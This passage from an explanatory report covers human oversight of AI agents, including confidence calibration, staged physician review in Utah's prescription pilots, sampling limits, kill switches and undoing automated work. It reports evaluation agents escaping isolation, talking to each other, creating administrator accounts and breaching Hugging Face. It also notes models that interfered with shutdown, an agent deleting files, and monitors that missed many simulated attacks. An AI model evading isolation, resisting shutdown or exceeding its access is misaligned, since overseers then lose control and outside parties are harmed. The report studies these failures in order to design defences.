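The rule requires a probability of error for each case. The simplest approach is to ask the agent how confident it is and send the doubtful cases to a person. Studies from 2026 suggest that an agent's stated confidence is a poor basis for deciding which cases to leave unreviewed.

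In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, examined each finished solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Chance of ranking a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
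| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column matters most for choosing cases. It gives the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would score 50%. An operator can correct estimates that are uniformly too high by comparing past estimates with results. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2 Codex, and the corrected estimates were accurate on average. But this correction doesn't change the order of the cases. If the model gives its successes and failures similar estimates, the corrected estimate is about 35% for nearly every task, and the operator still doesn't know which ones to review.

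Telling the second agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, helped somewhat. The share of failed solutions that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. The bug-hunting prompt also seemed to improve the ranking for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT, though 100 tasks were too few to be sure. It raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task, which is still much less than a person would cost.

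Confidence may work better on other tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents were overconfident, but concluded that their confidence scores were useful for ranking cases. Confidence seems less useful on longer tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence in the later steps. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search systematically made agents overconfident, so searching for more evidence doesn't necessarily help.

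Even when a model's confidence contains useful information, the model may not act on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never declined, however large the penalty. When the researchers instead declined on a model's behalf whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold, all ten models scored better on a very hard exam. GPT-5-mini's average score under high penalties, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten scores were still below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher.

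Models also differ widely in how readily they hand over a case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when that accuracy was about 53%, while four models still escalated half at 91% or more. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted how readily it escalated. Without the accuracy figure, the models behaved overconfidently in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case.

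Instructions can improve this behaviour. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and gave it more time to reason. The share of cases in which it made the better choice by that measure rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Further training brought a small Qwen model to nearly 100%, but only while its prompt included the accuracy figure. Without it, the model generated made-up figures and its score fell to about 84%. The training had mostly taught the model to do a short calculation, which ordinary software can do without mistakes if given a reliable probability.

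The models named in these studies all came out before the middle of 2026, and newer ones may be better at assessing their own work. An operator can test this by recording an agent's confidence on cases that a person reviews anyway. Until then, it would be safer to add cases to the review queue when confidence is low, but not to leave cases out because confidence is high. It is better to choose cases mainly by facts that software can check, such as whether the supplier is new, its bank details have changed or the invoice differs from the purchase order.

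### Removing a checkpoint in stages

An operator can remove a human checkpoint gradually. At first a person approves every action before it takes effect, then reviews every action afterwards, and finally reviews only a sample. The results of each stage help the operator decide whether to start the next one.

Utah is testing this approach in medicine. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported that the state had approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system can choose only from approved topical treatments and does not treat severe acne. Utah also lets Legion, another company, use AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, on terms that the Utah Department of Commerce has published.

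| | Nolla: first prescriptions for acne | Legion: renewals of psychiatric drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | First 100 patients | First 250 requests |
| A physician reviews every case afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 requests |
| A physician reviews a sample | From then on | From then on |
| Agreement with physicians needed to move on | 95% | Over 98%, then over 99% |

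According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently review each of Nolla's prescriptions in the first stage. That stage must last at least four weeks, and the second at least eight. To move on, Nolla also needs written approval from the state and must have had no serious adverse events. For the last stage, ABC News describes a monthly review of 10% of prescriptions, but Becker's and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describe weekly samples. ABC News adds that a physician will always review cases that involve a side effect or that the system has escalated.

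Nolla's lower agreement target makes sense under the decision rule, because the wrong acne cream usually does less harm than the wrong psychiatric drug. Regardless of the model's confidence, Legion's system also hands a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

Agreement is an imperfect measure of safety. Automation bias may inflate it unless the physicians choose a treatment before they see the system's choice. Disagreements also vary in importance. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs in an older Utah pilot, grades each disagreement by its medical risk. According to an early update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, none of the reported cases had exceeded "minor-to-moderate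 risk".

Doctronic's first results depend heavily on how the company counts agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew a drug. In the other cases, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the request. At least one physician thought the renewal was appropriate in 97% of cases. The second review could only raise this figure, because it excluded renewals that the first physician had approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

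Doctronic was still in its first stage after seven months, so the stages have not been a formality. They also affected how the state responded when 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked it to suspend the pilot in April 2026. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It will not be able to make that argument once the pilot reaches its later stages.

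In a company's accounts department, the second stage is useful only if staff can find and reverse a mistake before the money is gone. The company could have its agents schedule payments two days ahead so that staff have time to review them.

### What a clean sample can prove

The 3/<i>n</i> rule of thumb for test runs, often called the rule of three, also applies to samples of live work. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen items and finds no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. By the same rule, if none of Nolla's 100 first-stage patients had a serious adverse event, that would show only that the rate of such events is below about 3%. With 500 patients and no such events, the limit would fall to 0.6%.

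The limit is higher when reviewers find errors. If physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, Nolla would meet its 95% target exactly, but the true rate of disagreement could still be around 10%. A larger first stage would give a more precise estimate but take more of the physicians' time.

An error rate below 1% may not be good enough either. The invoice pipeline makes 50 errors a day, yet a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 22% of the time. The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer catches only 60%, a clean sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.7%. If a tired reviewer approves everything, the sample will appear clean whatever the error rate.

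Rare large losses are a bigger problem. A random sample of 300 from the company's 10,005 invoices has only a 14% chance of including any of the five large ones. The company should keep reviewing all five and sample only from the rest. Errors can also cluster. If the agents misread every invoice from one small supplier, a random sample could easily miss them all. Sampling some invoices from each type of supplier would make this less likely.

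The results apply only to the system that produced them. Doctronic's physicians judged 31% of the system's clinical escalations to be overly cautious, and the company has said it can tune the system to approve more renewals. That might well be an improvement, but the earlier 91% would not cover the newly approved cases, which the earlier system had sent to a physician. After a new model, prompt or type of case, the operator should start counting again, and for a large change it should return to an earlier stage.

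Reviewers who check only a small sample are also slow to notice an unannounced change. Suppose a system like Nolla's issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians checked 10% of them. If an update raised the error rate from 1% to 3%, the physicians would find an average of three errors a month instead of one. But even at the old rate, they would find three or more in about 8% of months by chance, so one bad month would not prove that anything had changed. Each month that the change went unnoticed, about 20 more patients would receive the wrong prescription.

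## Stopping a running system, undoing its work and falling back on people

A company may be able to stop an automated system within seconds of realising that it has gone wrong. Reversing what the system has done takes longer and is sometimes impossible, and people may have to do its work by hand in the meantime. Trading firms have more rules and experience for all of this than AI companies do. OpenAI rebuilt its emergency procedures in 2026 after taking ten days to shut down one family of models.

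### Kill switches from trader to exchange

A kill switch stops a single firm's or operator's system and cancels its outstanding orders or actions. Article 12 of RTS 6 requires European firms that trade by algorithm to have one. Under the UK's copy of the rule, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including its clients' orders, at every venue it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, information it needs to stop one faulty algorithm without stopping everything.

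ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that the rule allows a firm with several trading systems to use a mixture of switches and procedures rather than a single switch, as long as one decision can withdraw all its orders, or any subset, at once.

| Who acts | What they can stop | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | Their own orders | The trader may not know that anything is wrong |
| Firm | All its unexecuted orders, at every venue | Staff have to find the faulty system or stop everything |
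| Broker | One customer's orders through that broker | The customer may also trade through other brokers |
| Exchange | One member's orders on that exchange | It cannot reach orders on other exchanges |

The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, requires exchanges to have their own way to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in three situations: when the member asks because it cannot delete them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, and after the exchange or a regulator suspends the member. The same article, as reproduced by Better Regulation, lets a clearing member ask the exchange to suspend a trader's access. Clearing members have a strong reason to ask, because they must pay if a customer whose trades they guarantee cannot.

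### Deciding when to use the switch

Knight's technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC noted that the router normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so turning it off was a serious step. Waiting was still far more expensive. At Knight's average rate of loss, ten more minutes of investigation cost about $100 million. If stopping a healthy router would have cost $1 million in lost business, and *p* is the probability that the router is faulty, then stopping at once is better whenever

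p × $100 million > (1 − p) × $1 million

which is true for any *p* above about 1%. Staff who expect to be blamed for a false alarm will wait for much stronger evidence than that. A firm therefore needs to tell them in advance that they may stop a system on suspicion. RTS 6 also requires that compliance staff can either use the kill switch themselves or reach someone who can at any time.

Software can stop a system without waiting for a person. At Knight, some of one trading group's strategies already shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, but the router had no similar control.

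Many exchanges also offer cancellation on disconnect. If a firm's connection drops, the exchange cancels the firm's waiting orders, because the firm can no longer see or change them. But a network fault lasting a few seconds can then remove orders that were protecting the firm against a loss.

### Stopping an agent and everything it started

Ending an agent's own process is usually simple, but an agent may have passed work to other software that keeps running.

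| What may continue | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| Other agents that it started | Stop every agent working on the same task |
| Jobs that it queued or scheduled | Freeze the queue until someone has checked it |
| Passwords, access tokens and accounts | Revoke them, including any that the agent created |
| Requests that other systems have accepted | Ask each system to cancel, then check whether it did |

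Article 12's rule about tracing each order is useful here. If every sub-agent, queued job and tool call carries the identifier of the original task, the operator can find them all with one command. Otherwise, the operator has to search system by system during the emergency.

Some companies sell tools for stopping agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. These levels resemble those in trading, although Axios doesn't report how long stopping takes.

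TechTarget, a technology publisher, recommends running the kill switch outside the agent's own software and sending the stop command directly, instead of having the agent check for it at intervals. An agent that checks every 30 seconds will run for another 15 seconds on average after the command is sent. In that time, the agent that deleted a developer's files at about 466 a second would have removed roughly 7,000 more. Some models have also interfered with attempts to stop them, which is another reason to use a switch that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

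TechTarget also recommends that an agent lock itself if it loses contact with the system that controls it, much like cancellation on disconnect. An operator can enforce this by issuing credentials that expire after, say, 60 seconds unless the control system renews them. If a network failure blocks the stop command, the agent still loses its access within a minute.

### How long OpenAI took to stop its agents

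The best public record of a large stop comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents meant to work separately and without internet access found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published the dates of its response in a technical report.

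| Date | Time since the alert | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | – | A security tool reports unusual activity, and OpenAI starts stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | 1 day | Staff remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents created, disable 311 storage areas they used for messages, and block the evaluation from running at all |
| 23 July | 4 days | Staff report that all work involving the main family of models has stopped |
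| 25 July | 6 days | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | 10 days | Staff find and shut down another copy from the same family |

The last entry shows that the report of 23 July was incomplete. Finding everything that was running took much longer than stopping it, so OpenAI is now building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, workload or task.

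The stop also came too late for Hugging Face, which had disclosed the break-in three days before the alert. Fortune (2026) reports that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated separately and found that Hugging Face overcame the attack only because many of the agents no longer existed. They could not establish why, but thought OpenAI had probably ended those agents' evaluations without realising what the agents were doing.

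OpenAI had missed an earlier chance. On 4 July heavy activity by the agents crashed an internal service. The security team rebuilt it, closed one weakness and let the evaluations resume. In late May another team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people leading the July response did not understand its significance. The agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. Knight's engineers made a similar mistake when they rolled back the router's software while it was still trading. In both cases staff changed a system and let it keep running before they understood the fault.

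### OpenAI's new response times

OpenAI has since connected automatic monitors, which examine models' reasoning and actions, to a system that can page staff at any hour. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

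The second limit is well designed, because staff who are unsure have to pause. But the time limits are long by trading standards. Together they allow up to an hour, and Knight's router ran for only 45 minutes. They suit an intrusion that develops over days better than a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. It says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The timing estimate comes from running the monitors on an incident that OpenAI had already studied, so they may do less well on a new kind of misbehaviour.

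OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases, and it is working on software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page. In September 2026 it told members of Congress that its engineers were still developing automated shutdown, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). By then, lawmakers had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let US officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model.

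An automatic stop works only if the monitor that triggers it detects the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for this test, so the results don't show how often the monitoring would miss ordinary faults, but they are a reason to also give people a switch to stop the system.

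### What a stop leaves behind

Article 12 covers only unexecuted orders, so a kill switch cannot reverse trades that have already happened. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still had its unwanted long and short positions. These nearly cancelled out in value, which gave Knight some protection if the whole market moved, but they were in different companies, so it could still lose money if individual share prices moved. Many of the sales were also short sales of shares that Knight did not own and had not arranged to borrow, so it had to find the shares before it could deliver them.

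Stopping can create a new risk if it interrupts a two-part trade. Suppose a firm sells $10 million of an index fund and starts buying the underlying shares to offset the sale. If someone presses the kill switch after the firm has bought $6 million, the remaining $4 million is not offset, and a 2% rise in prices would cost the firm $80,000. A firm that can cancel a subset of its orders can stop the faulty algorithm and let this purchase finish. ESMA similarly suggests that a firm-wide kill switch should come with gradual procedures, to limit the risk of disorderly markets.

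Messages are the hardest thing to see among what remains after a system is stopped. A trade may be binding before the firm's own records show it, as with the missing third execution in the pension fund's order, so staff need to reconcile those records with the exchange's before they restart anything.

### Cancelling erroneous trades

US exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price was too far from a reference price, usually the last price before the trade. Apex Fintech Solutions' *Clearly Erroneous Trade Policy* gives the thresholds for CODA Markets, a US trading venue.

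| Trade | Normal hours | Before the open and after the close |
|---|---|---|
| Share price up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Share price from $25 to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Share price above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| Event affecting five or more securities | 10% | 10% |
| Event affecting 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

The threshold for cancelling trades rises with the number of stocks affected. A firm that makes a mistake in one stock priced at $60 may be able to have a trade cancelled if it was 3% from the right price. If the same mistake affects 20 stocks, the price must be off by at least 30%.

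The 30% rule was a response to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, after which the exchanges decided to cancel trades at least 60% away from earlier prices. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2010), traders found this process unclear and it caused further confusion. Under the New York Stock Exchange's proposed replacement, published by GovInfo, the exchange would cancel every trade in a large event that was 30% or more from the reference price, instead of choosing the percentage after the event.

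Knight was the first large test of the new rule. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012), the exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, and only at prices at least 30% from the opening price. Mondo Visione lists a cut-off of $4.68 for the stock WZE, which implies an opening price of $3.60. The exchange would therefore not have cancelled a purchase at $4.60, nearly 28% above the opening price.

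The thresholds for single stocks would have helped Knight much more. The SEC found that 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume. In normal hours, the thresholds for single stocks are all 10% or less, so some trades in each of the 37 would probably have qualified.

There are good reasons not to rescue a firm in this position. Suppose an investor sold 1,000 shares to Knight at a price 12% too high and used the money to buy another company's shares. Cancelling the first trade would leave the investor with both companies' shares and not enough cash to pay for them. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said that clear rules on which trades exchanges could cancel had given the market certainty, according to a summary of her statement in CMS's *SEC* (2012).

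Members also generally have only 30 minutes after a trade to ask for a review. A firm in Knight's position that stopped its router before asking would have missed the deadline for trades made in the first 15 minutes. Exchanges can also start a review themselves.

Exchanges have since made cancellation rarer. Most US shares now trade under a system of price limits, which reduces the need to cancel trades later by preventing orders from executing at absurd prices. In a filing published in the Federal Register (2022), one exchange proposed to make its rules permanent and to limit reviews of trades during normal hours. Rule text that an exchange filed with the SEC excludes most of these trades from review unless the stock is outside the price-limit system.

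### When settlement becomes final

Until a trade settles, the two sides can agree to cancel it, but neither can cancel it alone. Settlement finality is the point after which the transfer of shares or money is legally irrevocable, even if one side goes bankrupt. Each settlement system's rules define that point, and a 1998 EU directive protects completed transfers from reversal by a bankruptcy court. After that point, a firm can correct a mistake only with a new transaction in the opposite direction, which needs the other side's consent or a court order.

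Citibank took only hours to reverse the $81 trillion entry, which never left its own books, but needed two years and an appeal to win the right to the Revlon money that some lenders had kept.

A faster settlement cycle makes trades final sooner. Knight's trades of 1 August 2012, a Wednesday, were due to settle the following Monday. Under today's one-day standard they would have settled on Thursday.

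### Undoing an agent's half-finished work

An agent's tools have no shared rule about finality, so its operator has to work out for each tool when an action becomes permanent. The problem is hardest when a stop interrupts a task with several steps. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a general solution for databases in *Sagas* (1987). The programmer divides a long task into steps T₁, T₂, … Tₙ and writes a compensating step for each one, C₁, C₂ and so on, that reverses its effect. If the task stops after the third step, the software runs

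T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

and undoes the latest step first, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Suppose the pipeline handling the pension fund's missing zero wrongly decides that the fund bought 50,000 shares, and someone stops the pipeline after it has acted on that decision.

| Step | Compensating step | Works until |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve cash for 50,000 shares | Release the extra cash | The custodian pays it out |
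| Change the quantity in the fund's books | Post a reversing entry | Any time, but others may have used the wrong figure |
| Send the custodian a corrected instruction | Send a cancellation, which the broker must also accept if the trade has matched | Settlement |
| Email the broker about the correction | Send a second email | The broker may already have acted on the first |

Compensation does not return everything to its earlier state. The fund's books will show two extra entries, and the broker will still have seen the email. In the Hugging Face incident, agents copied some private data into a public dataset. OpenAI and Hugging Face could remove the dataset, but not any copies that other people had made.

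Operators can limit the damage by putting the irreversible steps of each task last, after all the checks. They can also delay those steps. An email held in an outbox for ten minutes can be cancelled during that time, and Railway's customers now have 48 hours to undo a deletion.

An operator may also stop an agent after it has acted but before it has recorded the action. If the action was a payment, the agent may pay again when it restarts. To prevent this, the agent can attach a unique reference to each payment, and the bank can refuse a second payment with the same reference. Without such a reference, someone has to check the bank's records before restarting the task.

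A hard stop that revokes every credential also blocks the compensating steps, so the people or software making the repairs should have separate access. They should copy what the agent left before deleting anything. When OpenAI rebuilt its internal service in early July, it also wiped the agents' messages, which might have alerted staff to what the agents were doing. On 20 July it saved the agents' files before removing them and found Hugging Face credentials in them, which helped it connect the two incidents.

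### When the automated path is down

On 31 January 2023, criminals took control of servers belonging to ION. Many brokers use ION's software to process trades in derivatives, which are contracts, such as futures, whose value depends on something else. ION shut off access to some of its services. *One-fifth of CME clearing members hit by Ion hack* reports that the outage affected 42 of ION's clients, including about 20% of the clearing members of CME Group, the largest US futures exchange operator. Some had to process trades by hand.

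Two days into the outage, CFTC staff (2023) said it was also affecting some clearing members' ability to send the regulator their data. The CFTC uses this data for a weekly report on traders' positions, which was still behind schedule more than a month after the attack (Insurance Journal, 2023).

The second attack hit a single firm, the US brokerage arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), which discovered on 8 November 2023 that ransomware had encrypted its data and programs. The unit settled US Treasury trades for other firms and had $23.5 billion of assets at the end of 2022, according to Insurance Journal. According to BTW Media's summary of the SEC's order, the unit cut its links to clearing firms and agents, which stopped the attack from spreading but also kept the unit from settling trades normally. Customers sent their trades through other firms, and a messenger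 carried settlement data on a USB drive, according to Fortune (2023).

The security website PCrisk's *ICBC Hack Raises Questions As To US Treasury Cyber Readiness* reports that the attack left the unit owing its settlement bank, BNY Mellon, $9 billion for unsettled trades. If that figure is right, the unit ran up a debt equal to more than a third of its assets a year earlier because of a few days without automation.

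Its records took much longer to repair. Tech Monitor reports that the unit failed to keep accurate books for nearly four months. The SEC did not fine it, citing its prompt repairs and cooperation, according to Banking Dive. In both outages, firms fairly quickly found a way to keep trading, then spent weeks or months working out exactly what they had done. Unless staff working by hand record each transaction in a form that the system can load later, the repair will take longer than the outage.

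People also struggle to replace a system that is highly automated. If the STP rate is normally *s*, an outage multiplies the manual work by

1 ÷ (1 − s)

When a system with an STP rate of 98% stops, staff who normally handle 200 exceptions out of 10,000 trades have to handle all 10,000, or 50 times as many. People now type in fewer than 0.02% of the allocations that reach DTCC's matching system, so entering them all by hand would take more than 5,000 times as much work. No firm keeps that many spare staff, so a realistic plan covers only the most urgent transactions, such as large trades due that day, and holds the rest.

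A company that relies on agents faces the same problem, and may share its supplier with most of its competitors. If one AI company's models become unavailable, all its customers will need an alternative at once. Switching to another company's model is quicker than hiring people, but it changes the agent's behaviour and needs to be tested before an emergency. Breeden asked whether important financial firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems from scratch. She also suggested that one institution might take over another's basic functions, as Ukrainian banks have arranged to do since 2022.

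Restarting can be slow even when the technology works. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Five weeks after the alert, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. A bank that stopped its payment agents for this long would need another way to pay its suppliers.

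### Whether people can still do the work

A fallback needs enough staff, and they must still remember how to do the job. Airline pilots are a useful comparison because they use automation nearly all the time but must take over when it fails. Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Their ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks normally handled by automation, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position or recognising a failed instrument.

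Doctors may lose some skill within months of starting to use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI system for finding growths in the bowel. Before the system was introduced, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, in examinations without the AI, they found at least one in 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload may account for some of the fall.

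Newer staff may never learn the skill. In Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a test afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which a person taking over from a faulty agent would have to do.

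None of these studies involved settlement clerks, and comparable back-office measurements are hard to find. The pilots' results suggest that a clerk would remember how to enter an instruction but might struggle to work out which instruction was wrong. Unfamiliar backup tools make this harder, as they did for the Citigroup employee who credited $81 trillion.

Practice is the obvious remedy and need not be expensive. TechTarget recommends regular shutdown drills that measure how long a stop takes and confirm that it revokes the agent's credentials. A company could extend the drill by having staff do the agents' work for a few hours with the backup tools. It could also send a small random share of ordinary cases to people every day. If agents process 10,000 invoices a day and a person needs six minutes to process one from scratch, 1% of them would take ten hours of staff time a day. The company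 could run the same invoices through its agents without letting them pay, and compare the results to estimate the agents' error rate.

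## Market-wide halts and agents that react alike

A kill switch protects the firm that uses it, but if many firms stop trading at once, a market can run out of buyers. This happened in the Flash Crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. US prices began to move abnormally fast, and many trading firms' software paused or cut back, as designed. Prices then collapsed and recovered, mostly within half an hour. Controls inside each firm could not have prevented the crash, because they check only that firm's orders and have no information about what other firms are about to do.

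### How the buyers disappeared

Staff of the SEC and the CFTC reconstructed the day in a joint report that September. Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company's algorithm was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

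This rule treats high volume as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, high-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000 because the same contracts keep changing hands, the algorithm's sales rise from 900 a minute to 4,500, although no new buyer has appeared. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 E-mini contracts, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund company completed its sale in about 20 minutes, whereas it had once needed more than five hours to sell the same number.

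By then, bids for the E-mini had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) detected that waiting orders could set off a chain of further sales, and it paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

In the 23 minutes after the pause, long-term sellers still sold over 110,000 more contracts than they bought, but long-term buyers' net purchases were now about as large. The pause seems to have helped by giving buyers time to place orders, although a single event cannot prove that prices would have kept falling without it.

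It also covered only futures. Many firms that normally quote prices for individual shares had withdrawn, leaving placeholder quotes that nobody expected to trade at. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by 60% or more from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. At the time, the market-wide circuit breaker paused all share trading only if the Dow Jones index fell by at least 10%. The Dow fell by about 9%, and even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading that late in the day.

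### The dispute over the cause

CME objected to the emphasis on the fund company, pointing out that the company's sales made up less than 9% of volume while the algorithm was running, and that more than half of them took place as prices were rising. Economists who examined all of that day's E-mini trades found that 16 high-frequency accounts had made almost a third of them. They concluded that these traders did not start the crash but made it worse by competing for the few remaining bids.

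David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued that market makers had been losing money to better-informed traders for hours before the crash, which gave them a reason to leave the market. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko replied that the warning measure behind this argument peaked only after the crash. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that the trading that normally keeps futures prices in line with those of an equivalent share fund had broken down, so buyers in one market were not supporting prices in the other.

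In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. His orders may have added to the pressure on the afternoon of the crash, but he had used the same technique on many other days when the market did not crash.

Most of these explanations are compatible, since a large sale does more damage when buyers are already leaving. The dispute matters less for a halt than for most other remedies, because an exchange can pause trading without knowing why prices are falling. A rule against large sell algorithms would help only if such an algorithm caused the fall.

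### Circuit breakers and price bands

US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987 and revised them after the Flash Crash. The current rules measure the fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
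| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The other two levels have never come into use.

Individual shares also have price bands, under a system called limit up-limit down. For S&P 500 companies whose shares cost more than $3, the band is 5% above and below the average price over the past five minutes. For most smaller companies with shares above $3 it is 10%, and for cheaper shares it is wider. The bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

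If a large company's shares have averaged $40, nobody can trade them below $38 or above $42. An order to sell at $37 has to wait. If the lowest offer stays at $38 for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the shares pauses them for five minutes and then restarts trading with an auction. This price band works like a hard block on price, except that every exchange applies it to every firm. It would have stopped the one-cent trades of 2010 even though many market makers had left.

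### When halts added to the trouble

US shares opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in China. The price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities, an average of nearly three each. Most of these securities were exchange-traded products, mainly funds that hold a basket of shares and are themselves traded like shares.

Normally, if such a fund becomes cheaper than the shares it holds, traders buy the fund and sell the shares until the gap closes. That morning many of the underlying shares were paused or had not yet opened, so traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth or offset the risk of buying them. One fund that held every company in the S&P 500 in equal amounts fell by more than 40%, while the index was down about 5%. Each pause protected trading in one security but removed a price that traders needed for others. Exchanges later changed their reopening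 procedure so that a pause continues if buy and sell orders are still badly out of balance.

China had a worse experience with its first market-wide breaker, which took effect in January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached both levels. On 7 January it had fallen 5% within a quarter of an hour of the opening. The fall reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed, so the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

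The gap between the two levels was probably too narrow. After a 5% fall, investors knew that a further drop of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. The US levels are six or seven points apart. But investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Prices rose the day after the suspension, then fell about 5% the following Monday with no breaker in force.

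### Selling before the halt

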